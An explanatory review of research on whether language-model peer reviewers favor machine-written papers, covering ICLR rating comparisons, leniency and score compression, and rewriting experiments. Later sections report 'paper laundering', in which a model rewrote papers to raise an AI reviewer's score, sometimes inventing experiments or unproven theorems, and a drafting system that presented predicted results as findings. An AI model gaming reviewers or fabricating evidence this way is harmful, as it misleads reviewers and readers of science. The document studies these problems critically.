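# Do language-model reviewers favor machine-written papers?

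## How language models review papers, and what would count as favoritism

Journals and conferences use peer review to decide which scientific papers to publish. A few researchers in the field read a manuscript, describe its strengths and weaknesses and, at most conferences, give it a score. A language-model reviewer is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that reads the whole manuscript and produces both the written review and the score, with no human setting the score. Many authors now write with the same programs, so a machine may be rating text that a machine wrote. Since 2025, several groups have reported that such texts are rated higher than comparable human ones.

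Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, particularly the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes the reviews and ratings of both accepted and rejected papers. ICLR's workload explains the appeal of automation. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions in its 2026 round, according to its retrospective, and accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%. For the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, attached one clearly labelled machine review to every main-track submission in 2026. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, surveyed the rules of 63 conferences in the field and found no other with its own machine reviewing system, though 32 let human reviewers use language models for limited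 purposes such as fixing grammar.

### From manuscript to rating

Experimenters first use software to convert a paper's PDF to text, sometimes with images of the figures, and usually remove author names and any line that reveals the conference's decision. They then give the text to the model with a prompt, which is mostly a copy of the form that human reviewers fill in. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) includes its full prompt. The prompt assigns the model the role of an ICLR 2026 reviewer and lists the questions from the conference's guide: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how much the work matters. The model must then provide a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions to the authors, a rating and a confidence level. The rating must be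 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it, and 8 a good paper.

The model writes its rating in the same output as its criticism, so a second run on the same paper can produce a different rating. For that reason, Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, generated every review three times and took the mean. Other parts of the set-up vary more. Fichtl and colleagues had their models fill in the ICLR form one field at a time, with each field conditioned on the ones before it. The resulting reviews were very long, with OpenAI's GPT-5 averaging 3,447 words against 454 for human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI's system worked in several stages, could run code and search the web, and produced all its reviews in under 24 hours.

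To turn ratings into decisions, experimenters average several reviews and compare the average with a threshold. The most elaborate version is the simulated conference in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Three machine reviewers rate a paper independently, simulated authors reply, and the reviewers revise their ratings. A simulated area chair (the senior researcher who weighs the reviews) then adds a verdict and a rating, and the paper is accepted if the average reaches 6. Every role uses the same underlying model. On 100 real ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted, the simulation's decisions matched the real ones 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with human scores. The simulation therefore partly reflects which papers humans like.

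### What "machine-written" means

Studies of favoritism use the phrase for three rather different things.

A language model writes the text of a machine-drafted paper and usually supplies its idea and reported results. Li and colleagues generated their papers with a program that searches the literature, picks an idea, designs an experiment and writes the paper section by section. The program did not run the experiments because that would have taken too long. Instead, the model predicted the results, and the papers report those predictions as findings.

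A machine-rewritten paper is a human-written paper that a language model has reworded, with the research meant to stay the same. Many authors do something close to this before they submit.

A paper is machine-assisted if a detector finds more than a set share of machine-like text in it. The label doesn't show how the model was used; it may have drafted the whole introduction or smoothed the English throughout. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) sets the threshold at 15%, and 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025 exceeded it. A human submitted each of these machine-assisted reviews and at least approved its rating.

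Detectors rely on a few regularities in text. The method that Sharma and colleagues use starts with word frequencies in texts of known human and known machine origin. It then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the words in a new document, and the machine share of that mixture is the estimate. Other detectors measure perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a given language model, and flag text that is too predictable. Commercial products such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of human texts and machine counterparts.

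All of these methods have difficulty with human writing that a model has polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on about 50,000 peer reviews of known origin. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged none of the purely human ones, but it labelled 3.1% of polished human reviews as machine-written. GPTZero did about the same. A stricter threshold does not help much. For the detector in *SnapJudge* (2026), a threshold high enough to spare the polished reviews also let most machine-written ones through. The word-frequency method instead tends to treat polished reviews as human. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread barely changed its estimate. Sharma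 and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss text from models other than OpenAI's, because its machine sample came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Saha and colleagues also point out that error rates on reviews do not carry over to papers, because a paper contains many passages as short as a review, and its author's style may set off the detector in all of them. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to point area chairs to suspicious papers, and acted only where a human found concrete evidence such as invented references.

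### How machine ratings compare with human ones

Two studies from August 2026 compared current language-model reviewers with human reviewers on ICLR 2026 papers, and their results disagree. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 randomly chosen submissions in the version that the human reviewers had read. The models were GPT-5 and two with openly available weights, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

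| Reviewer | Mean, all 50 papers | Accepted (21) | Rejected (29) | Gap | Correlation with human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

All three models give much higher ratings than the human reviewers do. GPT-5 still rates accepted papers above rejected ones, with a gap a bit over half as large as the human reviewers'. The other two give nearly every paper an 8, and their ratings carry almost no information about whether a paper was accepted.

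Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used 300 papers on matched topics: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks, the higher honor. The median human ratings for the three groups were 4.0, 5.33 and 6.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both had medians of 4, 6 and 6, and their ratings for rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the human ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about two points higher in every group, with medians of 6, 8 and 8, and gave an 8 to 16 of the 100 rejected papers. None of the models separated posters from talks, and none ever used 0 or 10. Their ratings may vary less partly because each model gave one rating on a six-step scale, while the human figure averages several.

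The two studies used different models and prompts, and perhaps different kinds of papers, which may explain why their results differ so much. Alharbi found that the public file of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, revised after review, whereas the file of a rejected paper is the version reviewers saw. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove decision notices from their files, so their models probably read improved versions of the accepted papers, which would widen the gap in scores between accepted and rejected papers. It would not explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers a median of 4. Prompts and files can't explain Gemini's extra two points either, because all three models had the same ones. The choice of model clearly matters a good deal, and the claim that language-model reviewers inflate scores is too broad for 2026.

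These results show two tendencies that are easy to confuse, leniency and score compression. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to rate papers higher than human reviewers do, whoever wrote them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calls the average gap grade inflation. In the table above, it was 2.5 points for GPT-5 and 3.6 for each of the other two. Score compression is the bunching of ratings in a narrow band, so that weak and strong papers get nearly the same score. In the most extreme case, from Alharbi, two older open models that read only the text gave average ratings between 7.0 and 7.2 to groups of papers whose human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The same models caught only 12.1% of the 145 errors that Alharbi had planted in manuscripts, and a reviewer that misses most flaws has few reasons to lower a rating.

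The difference matters when a conference accepts papers above a score threshold. GPT-5 gave rejected papers an average score of 6.41, so a conference that accepted every paper it scored at 6 or above would have accepted most of the papers that humans rejected. Raising the threshold would fix much of this because GPT-5 still ranks papers in roughly the right order, but no threshold would help with Llama 4 Scout.

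Leniency can also be uneven. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, gave GPT-5-mini one reference paper for each possible score, using only papers whose human reviewers had all agreed on the score. Even with these examples, the model overrated papers that humans had scored low, but its ratings of good papers were close to the human ratings.

### A definition of favoritism

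Favoritism, in the sense that matters here, is a higher rating given because the text is machine-written, with the scientific content held equal. A simple model keeps it apart from the two habits above:

rating = *h* + *L* + *w* × (*q* − *h*) + *b* × *m* + noise

Here *h* is the average human rating over a set of papers, *L* is the reviewer's leniency, and *q* is the paper's quality on the human scale. The weight the reviewer gives to quality is *w*. It is 1 for a reviewer that separates good papers from bad as sharply as humans do, and 0 for one that ignores quality. Compression means that *w* is well below 1. The marker *m* is 1 for a machine-written paper and 0 for a human-written one, so *b* is the bonus for machine-written text, and favoritism means that *b* is above zero. The noise is whatever changes from run to run.

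A compressed reviewer can look biased even when *b* is exactly zero. In the table, GPT-5 has an *h* of 4.3, an *L* of 2.5, and a *w* of roughly 0.57, which is the ratio of its gap to the human one. It gives a human-written paper worth a 5 about 7.2, a lift of 2.2 points over the human rating. It gives a machine-written paper worth a 3 about 6.1, a lift of 3.1. The machine-written paper gains nearly a point more only because it was worse. In general, this false bonus is (1 − *w*) times the difference in quality between the two groups.

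Nobody observes *q* directly, and the usual stand-in, the average human rating, is noisy. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that one committee accepted. Human reviewers may also mark down prose that sounds machine-written, which would make the average rating too low for machine-written papers in particular.

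A bonus for machine-written papers can have several causes. A model might rate its own output above equally good text from others, which is called self-preference, or it might score any fluent and regular prose higher, whoever wrote it. Some of the bonus may be fair, because conferences ask reviewers about clarity on their forms, and a clearer paper is better in that respect.

### Four comparisons that go by the same name

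Researchers have looked for the bonus in four ways, and each leaves something different uncontrolled.

Li and colleagues matched papers by topic. They extracted keywords from 100 human-written ICLR papers, had their program draft papers from the same keywords, and sent both sets to the same machine reviewers. This keeps topic, page template and reviewer fixed, and leniency cancels out because it raises both sets' scores equally. But the two papers in a pair have different ideas and results, and the machine-written paper's results are predictions. The comparison measures the bonus plus *w* times the difference in quality, so interpreting it requires a separate human judgment of which papers are better.

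Rewriting experiments compare a paper with a reworded version of itself. The idea, data and results should stay the same, so any change in the rating should come from the wording. But a model that rewrites a paper can drop a caveat or strengthen a claim, and Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review sometimes added new content when the prompt did not forbid it. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made the most careful checks so far in *Style over Substance?* They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in four styles under explicit rules about what must not change, then compared each version with its original passage by passage. Between 57% and 80% of sentences were unchanged, and the versions scored between 0.895 and 0.982 on a measure of factual consistency with a maximum of 1. The lowest score was for the versions meant to sound unsure, which had nine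 times as many hedging words as the originals. That much hedging may change the claims themselves. Their main comparison is also between two Claude rewrites, one confident and one hesitant, so it measures a preference for a style. Testing whether reviewers favor machine-written text requires comparing a rewrite with the untouched original.

In a forced-choice test, the model sees two texts about the same piece of work, one by a human and one by a machine, and must pick the one it prefers. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments of this type by Laurito and colleagues, in which language-model assistants consistently preferred the option that a language model had presented. Because the model gives no ratings, leniency or a habit of giving everything a 7 cannot affect the result, and the test can detect preferences too small to show on a ten-point scale. For the same reason, it does not measure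 how many points the preference would add to a rating, or whether it would change any decision. The order of the two texts can sway the model, so experimenters have to balance it. One text may also contain more information than the other, which could affect the choice.

Conference records offer real papers and reviews on a larger scale than any experiment. Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 125,000 paper-review pairs, looking for an interaction effect: how much more a machine-assisted paper gains than a human paper when the reviewer changes from human to machine. They estimate it with a regression, and also by comparing the two kinds of review on the same paper. But "machine" here means a human who used a language model to an unknown extent, and a detector classified both the papers and the reviews. This comparison is also the most likely to show the false bonus described above. If machine-assisted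 papers are weaker on average and machine-assisted reviews use a narrower range of scores, an interaction effect will appear even if who wrote the paper does not affect any reviewer's judgment. Comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove this effect, because the weak papers still gain the most.

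## Papers drafted entirely by a language model

*LLM-REVal*, a simulated conference built by Li and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of whole papers. Its machine reviewer gave higher scores to 100 machine-drafted papers than to 100 human-written ICLR papers. Human readers who compared some of the same papers did not share that preference, and in a larger comparison from 2026, machine reviewers ranked human-written papers first.

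### How the papers were made and scored

Li and colleagues sampled ten human papers from each of ten topics. Six topics, including reasoning, code generation and hallucination, concerned language models, and the other four, including image generation and continual learning, came from elsewhere in machine learning. To produce the machine-written papers, their program used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate ideas from the human papers' keywords. The program dropped near-duplicates, ranked the rest and kept the top idea. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote the paper in the official ICLR template. The program looked up the references the model had added from memory and deleted any it could not verify.

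DeepSeek-R1 also filled every role in the review. Each paper's final score is the average of seven ratings, two from each of the three reviewers and one from the area chair. Because the same model proposed the ideas and judged the papers, the drafts may have matched its preferences from the start.

The simulation agreed with real ICLR decisions 73.7% of the time, but the test was made easier by leaving out borderline papers. The rejected papers had official scores of 1 to 4, and the accepted ones had 6 to 9. All of them were written by humans, so the test doesn't measure how well the simulation judges machine-drafted papers.

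### A small gap and a large difference in acceptance

The machine-drafted papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94, a gap of 0.28 before rounding. In head-to-head comparisons between papers with the same keywords, the machine-drafted paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%, and the two tied 8% of the time. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the machine-drafted papers and 49% of the human ones.

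A gap of 0.28 on a ten-point scale was enough to move acceptance by 29 percentage points because the scores bunched around the threshold of 6. Each paper had seven ratings, so the gap was about the same as raising two of them by one point each. The 35 rejected human papers that went on to a second round had averaged 5.66. If the other rejected papers were similar, the accepted ones averaged only about 6.2.

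Suppose the human papers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35, and 49% of the papers score 6 or above. Adding 0.28 to every score raises that share to 78%, the same as in the simulation. A machine-drafted paper would then beat a human one in 71% of pairs, close to the actual 72% when ties are left out. A standard deviation of about 0.35 therefore fits the reported results well.

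The same gap has a much smaller effect on acceptance when ratings are more spread out. Fichtl and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.9 for human ratings of ICLR 2026 papers and 1.0 for GPT-5's. A gap of 0.28 would raise acceptance from 49% to about 55% with the human spread and to about 60% with GPT-5's.

Raising the threshold can correct for general leniency, but it does not help here. If the conference accepted the top 100 of the 200 papers, about 65 would be machine-drafted and 35 human-written, based on the curves above.

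### Other reviewers and later rounds

Li and colleagues gave the papers on three topics (reasoning, code generation and self-supervised learning) to reviewers built on other models to test whether the gap was specific to DeepSeek-R1.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine-drafted papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

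They report the same pattern for Alibaba's Qwen3. GPT-4o and Gemini had no part in writing the papers, and Gemini's gap was the largest of the three, so the result does not depend on a model reviewing its own work. However, the replications changed the reviewer but not the papers, so anything unusual about this one drafting program would affect every row of the table. The reviewers are also models from 2025, and Flash-Lite was a small, cheap version of Gemini even then.

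Li and colleagues next put rejected papers through up to five rounds of revision. DeepSeek-V3 revised each paper in response to its machine reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 rated it again. After one revision, the average rating rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the 22 rejected machine-drafted papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human papers. All the machine-drafted papers had passed after two revisions, but 5% of the human papers had still not passed after five.

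Some of this improvement probably did not come from the revisions. When a noisy reviewer scores a paper unusually low, the next score tends to be higher even if the paper has not changed, an effect known as regression to the mean. The other models' scores offer a partial check because they were not used to choose which papers to revise. On papers that DeepSeek-R1 had scored low, its average score rose by 0.30, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.10, Qwen3's rose by 0.19 and Gemini's did not rise. The other three models had each given the unrevised papers an average above 6, so they would presumably have accepted many of the papers that DeepSeek-R1 rejected.

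The revisions did fix some real problems. Two of the study's authors went through the reviewers' complaints about the 22 machine-drafted papers and agreed that the revisions had improved the papers on 81 of those points. Li and colleagues report this as 47% of the 174 complaints that rewriting could address, but the counts in their appendix add up to 194, which would make it 42%.

They also argue that the human papers that never passed, many of which were about risks, biases or limitations, were undervalued. The evidence for this is thin. Real ICLR reviewers had given those papers about 5 out of 10, which is also below the threshold, and ICLR had accepted one of them.

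### Results that nobody measured

The drafting program in *LLM-REVal* predicted its results instead of running the experiments. An empirical paper is valuable mainly for its evidence, so the machine-drafted papers are useful at most for their ideas. A real conference that accepted 78 of the 100 would have published 78 papers with made-up numbers.

The predictions also make the gap in scores harder to interpret. When a model predicts how well its own method performs, the results can show a clear improvement on every test, while real experiments often produce small or mixed gains. If the predicted results looked better than the real ones, some of the 0.28-point gap came from the apparent findings rather than from who wrote the text. Li and colleagues suspect that writing style explains the gap, partly because human papers also scored higher after a model had polished them, but their comparison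 of whole papers cannot separate style from content.

A reviewer who has only the manuscript, whether a person or a language model, cannot tell predicted results from measured ones. Human readers can therefore judge only which paper looks better, assuming both report honest work.

### What human readers preferred

Li and colleagues ran such a check on 15 pairs of papers with the same keywords. The 13 annotators were all at graduate level or above in computer science. Ten were volunteers and three had co-written the study. Six of the 13 had never reviewed a paper. Two annotators read each pair independently, without being told which paper was machine-drafted, and chose the better one by ICLR's standards. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine-drafted paper in 33.3%.

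With two judgments on each of 15 pairs, those percentages represent 17 choices of the human paper, 10 of the machine-drafted paper and 3 ties. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The check therefore does not show that people prefer the human papers, but it makes it unlikely that the annotators shared the simulation's preference. The machine-drafted paper won 72% of untied pairs in the simulation and only 37% of the annotators' untied judgments.

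Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the machine-drafted paper had the largest lead. The machine-drafted papers averaged 6.5 and their counterparts 5.68. Luck will have contributed to many of those leads, so a second round of machine reviews would probably have narrowed them. Even an unbiased reviewer would disagree with human readers on some pairs picked this way if its scores were noisy enough.

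However, regression to the mean normally shrinks a lead without reversing it. If the two groups of papers were equally good on average and the machine scores carried some information about quality, the machine-drafted papers in these 15 pairs should have been somewhat better than the human-written ones, and the annotators should have leaned toward them. Instead, the annotators slightly preferred the human-written papers. That fits a reviewer that inflates its scores for machine-drafted papers, although 27 untied judgments are weak evidence.

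Figures and appendices would have identified the human papers, so Li and colleagues removed them, along with the passages that referred to them. This probably worked against the human papers, because the annotators read them with part of the evidence missing. On the other hand, the three co-authors knew what the study was about and may have recognized the machine-drafted papers from their style.

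### Made-up abstracts at a real conference

An earlier experiment, published by Cambridge University Press, used far more human reviewers but much shorter texts. *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024) used abstracts submitted to a 2023 conference on the psychology of decision-making. The team also had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write 20 abstracts of up to 700 words, one for each of 20 subfields, with hypotheses, methods and analyses for studies that had never taken place. Researchers who had submitted 305 real abstracts agreed to take part, and 217 scientists agreed to review. Each reviewer rated several real abstracts and one invented one, knowing that one was machine-written but not which. GPT-4 answered the same questions. The analysis covered 245 abstracts with both human and machine ratings, including all 20 invented ones.

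On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the human reviewers rated the real research 2.79 points above the invented research. GPT-4 rated it 0.12 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero given a standard error of 0.38. GPT-4 also could not tell which abstracts a machine had written. When rating from 0 to 10 how likely an abstract was to be machine-written, it scored the invented abstracts only 0.28 points above the real ones, while the human reviewers scored them 4.15 points higher.

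Shcherbiak and colleagues write in their discussion that the machine reviewer was "significantly favoring its own output", but their results do not support this. GPT-4 scored the invented abstracts no higher than the real ones, though it failed to mark them down.

GPT-4 may have missed the difference in quality altogether, or it may have noticed some of it and given machine-written text a bonus that cancelled it out. If GPT-4 had separated good work from bad about 57% as sharply as human reviewers did, roughly the figure for GPT-5 on ICLR papers, the real abstracts should have scored 1.6 points higher, and only a bonus of about 1.5 points could have cancelled that out. If it could barely tell good work from bad, no bonus is needed to explain the near-zero difference. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.23, compared with 0.38 between two human reviewers, so its trouble judging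 quality probably explains much of the result.

The human figure is also an imperfect measure of quality. The reviewers knew that they would see a machine-written abstract, and Shcherbiak and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given lower ratings to abstracts they suspected were machine-written. The models are also old now. A rerun with GPT-4o, the newest model they tried, did not give a significantly different result.

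### Machine-drafted papers with real experiments

By 2026, some drafting systems were running their own experiments. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an idea, plans a study, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper with no human help along the way. In 417 hours, it produced 166 machine-learning papers at a reported cost of about $1,120 each. The designers kept the weak papers and negative results, so the collection shows what the system typically produces.

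Volunteer reviewers rated 140 of these papers on ICLR's scale, in 282 reviews. The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave a paper more than 6. Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one review. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviews, only two averaged 6. On separate four-point scales, the papers scored 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Reviewers could inspect the code and experiment logs, and they raised integrity problems, such as unverifiable results or false references, for 39 of the 140 papers.

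These ratings came from people, so they cannot show whether machine reviewers favor such papers. Tang and colleagues also included no human-written papers for comparison. The 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in Fichtl and colleagues' sample averaged 4.3 from human reviewers, about a point higher, but the two groups of reviewers worked under different conditions. The FARS reviewers knew that a machine had written everything they read, which may have made them harsher. But their instructions were more lenient than ICLR's and told them to accept short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution. The ratings still suggest that machine-drafted papers in 2026 were usually well below the standard of a major conference when experts could examine more than the text. They also make it hard to believe that the 78% acceptance rate in *LLM-REVal* reflected merit, because its papers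 had no experiments behind them.

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-drafted papers with human ones and found that machine reviewers favored the human papers, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. The study used 143 of the FARS papers and all 247 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a venue for research written mainly by AI. Each was paired with a human paper, where possible on the same research problem and of the same type, such as a new method or a survey. One reviewer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with prompts from an earlier system called AI Scientist, ranked the human paper higher in 61.5% of the 390 pairs, with ties counted as half. The other, CycleReviewer, a smaller model trained on real peer reviews, did so in 68.5%.

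The human papers account for much of the contrast with *LLM-REVal*. Oh and colleagues used only papers that a leading venue had accepted, whereas Li and colleagues sampled from submissions. The machine-drafted papers also differed, because FARS had to report whatever its experiments produced, including failures. The two studies used different reviewer models, and CycleReviewer may have been trained on some of the human papers or reviews of them. No study has yet varied these factors one at a time.

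A reviewer that gives machine-written text a bonus can still rank the human paper first if the difference in quality is larger than the bonus. The difference here was probably large, since human reviewers gave FARS papers an average of about 3.2, while the accepted papers in Fichtl and colleagues' sample averaged 5.18. With a gap that large, people would presumably have picked the human paper much more often than two times in three. Oh and colleagues could identify the human paper in 90.5% of pairs just by counting how often each paper referred to its own sections, figures and tables. The machine reviewers missed much of the difference, but these rankings cannot show whether the cause was noise, score compression or a modest bonus for machine-written text.

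## Human papers rewritten by a language model

In rewriting experiments, a language model reviews each paper twice, once as originally written and once after a language model has rewritten it. This isolates the effect of the wording better than comparing machine-drafted papers with human ones, because the research is meant to stay the same.

Four experiments have found that language-model reviewers tend to favor the rewritten versions of human papers. But a rewrite can change the research as well as the wording, and scores vary between two reviews of an unchanged paper. The experiments differed greatly in how well they controlled for these two problems.

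### Two abstracts of the same paper

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between a human abstract and a machine-written abstract of the same paper. For each of 100 scientific papers, they gave a model the full text without the abstract and asked it for a new abstract about as long as the original. Without the length limit, the machine abstracts were two to three times as long. Another model, or sometimes the same one, then read both abstracts and had to recommend one for a literature review. The models choosing between abstracts were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5.

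The team ran the same test with product advertisements and film plot summaries. Human research assistants also chose between the texts without knowing which one a machine had written. The table shows how often each group chose the machine-written version.

| Text | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
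| Product advertisements | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Product advertisements | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human ones, so those abstracts may have been better. Laurito and colleagues therefore infer bias only where models choose the machine version more often than people do. For abstracts, that difference is 17 percentage points when GPT-4 is the writer and 11 when GPT-3.5 is, far below the 53 points for GPT-4's product advertisements.

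Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the experimenters showed every pair in both orders. In the abstract test, the share of first options chosen ranged from 40% for Qwen2.5, which favored the second option, to 58% for Llama 3.1. Showing both orders keeps this position bias from creating a false preference for machine text, but the bias still pulls a real preference toward 50%, the result for a model that chose purely by position. The effect is small here. With Qwen2.5's bias, a measured preference of 78% would mean about 85% in the choices that position did not decide.

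The human baseline is the weakest part of the experiment, and Laurito and colleagues describe it as preliminary. Only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of text, so one person's taste can move the average by several points. The researchers recruited them through an online job board, so most were probably not specialists in the papers' fields.

The two abstracts described the same research, but they may have included different findings because the writing model was not given the original abstract. If the machine-written abstract reported more of the results that matter for a literature review, a model's preference for it could be justified, and a non-specialist might not notice the difference. The experiment therefore compares two summaries of one study, a looser test than comparing two wordings of one summary. Another limitation is that all the models date from 2023 and 2024.

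### Polishing one paragraph at a time

Li and colleagues came closer to changing only the wording. To find out why their simulated conference preferred machine-drafted papers, they had a language model polish the phrasing of human papers, paragraph by paragraph, while keeping the content. Scores rose with the share of polished text. The average was 5.69 before polishing and 5.94 with 40% of the text polished.

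That 0.25-point gain is almost as large as the 0.28-point gap between machine-drafted and human papers in the main comparison, so wording alone could account for most of the gap. When a model revised rejected human papers in response to their machine reviews, their scores rose by 0.36 points from nearly the same starting point. Polishing produced about 70% of that gain without responding to any criticisms.

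The polished papers may have been a low-scoring group, though. They averaged 5.69 before polishing, while all 100 human papers in the study averaged 5.94. If Li and colleagues picked papers that had scored low, some of the gain would have appeared on a second review without any edits. But this regression to the mean would appear in full at the first new review and would not grow as the model polished more of the text. Scores rose with the share of polished text, which suggests that the edits had a real effect, though perhaps one smaller than 0.25.

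Working one paragraph at a time also makes it hard for a model to reorganize the argument or add a section. The model can still change "may improve" to "improves", and the experiment relies on it having followed its instructions. Li and colleagues found that most of the style features they measured, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, moved toward those of machine-drafted papers. These measures would not detect a missing caveat. Finding one would require comparing each passage with its original, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did for their variants of 504 papers.

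### Rewriting in response to a review

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave the rewriting model much more freedom. They coined the term "paper laundering" for an automatic rewrite that raises the score a machine reviewer gives a paper without improving the paper's science.

A machine reviewer rated 60 ICLR 2026 papers chosen at random. A second model then received each paper's source file, review and score, and had to rewrite the paper to answer the criticisms and earn a higher rating. It kept the figures, tables and appendix and returned a paper of about the same length, which the same reviewer rated. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents, and no person checked it.

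Baumann and colleagues used four sets of rewriting instructions, and in one they also asked for phrasing that would sway a machine reviewer. The rewriters were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the reviewers were those two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer.

The gain averaged 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across all of them and was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Because the papers were a random sample, a second review alone should not have raised the average. The gain is large enough to affect decisions. If these reviewers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0, as GPT-5's did in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, an extra 0.45 points would raise an acceptance rate of 49% to about 66%.

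The size of the gain depended on both the rewriting model and the reviewing model. GPT-5.4's rewrites gained more than GPT-5.1's with every reviewer, including GPT-5.1 itself. Claude also scored the rewritten papers higher than the originals, but its increases tended to be smaller than those of the two GPT reviewers.

Baumann and colleagues say Claude's smaller score increases are consistent with self-preference, because OpenAI's models did all the rewriting. But Claude may instead respond less to rewriting of any kind. Testing this would require having Claude rewrite papers too, then checking whether its rewrites raise the GPT reviewers' scores less, and Claude's scores more, than OpenAI's rewrites do. The experiment does show that rewriting by one developer's models can raise scores from another developer's reviewer.

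### What the rewriter changed

The rewrites in this experiment changed the research as well as the wording. The language model was instructed to address every weakness in the review and supply missing content, although it could not run new experiments.

Baumann and colleagues counted the words the rewriter added to and removed from the 60 papers. On average, it added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", to each paper and removed 29. It also added 34 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The numbers of linking words and stock academic phrases hardly changed.

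They also read five of the rewritten papers that had gained at least one point and compared them with the originals. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one rewrite reported accuracy figures from an invented experiment, another added a theorem without a proof, and a third added a section of generic answers to reviewers' questions. Other additions were interpretations of the results that the experiments did not support.

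If the first review complained that a test was missing and the new version contains an invented one, a reviewer who sees only the manuscript would normally give a higher score, and a human might well do the same. This is a serious weakness in automated review, but not a preference for machine-written text. The five papers came from those with large gains, so they do not show how common fabrication was among all 60. The study does not separate how much of the average gain of 0.45 came from better wording, answers to the reviewer's objections or false evidence.

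Baumann and colleagues consider the objection that rewriting may simply make papers better. They accept that a language model can improve readability, but argue that these rewrites added no scientific work and served the reviewer's preferences. That is a good argument against rewarding the invented material, but a weaker one against rewarding the other changes, since conferences ask reviewers to judge clarity. The study did not include human ratings of the rewritten papers, which could have shown how much of the increase in scores human reviewers would also have given.

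### Why one rewrite can work on several reviewers

The papers became more alike after they were rewritten. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and wording, and measured how close the papers were to one another. The average similarity rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. The papers were still about different subjects, so most of the increase probably came from shared phrasing and framing. The study reports 6,903 pairs, which is the number 118 texts would give. Sixty papers would give only 1,770, so some papers probably appeared in more than one version.

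The two machine reviewers also agreed with each other more than either agreed with human reviewers. GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores for the 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49, while the correlation between a machine score and a single human score was 0.15 (0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude). The correlation between human reviewers on the same papers was 0.14, so by this measure a machine reviewer agrees with a person about as well as a second person does.

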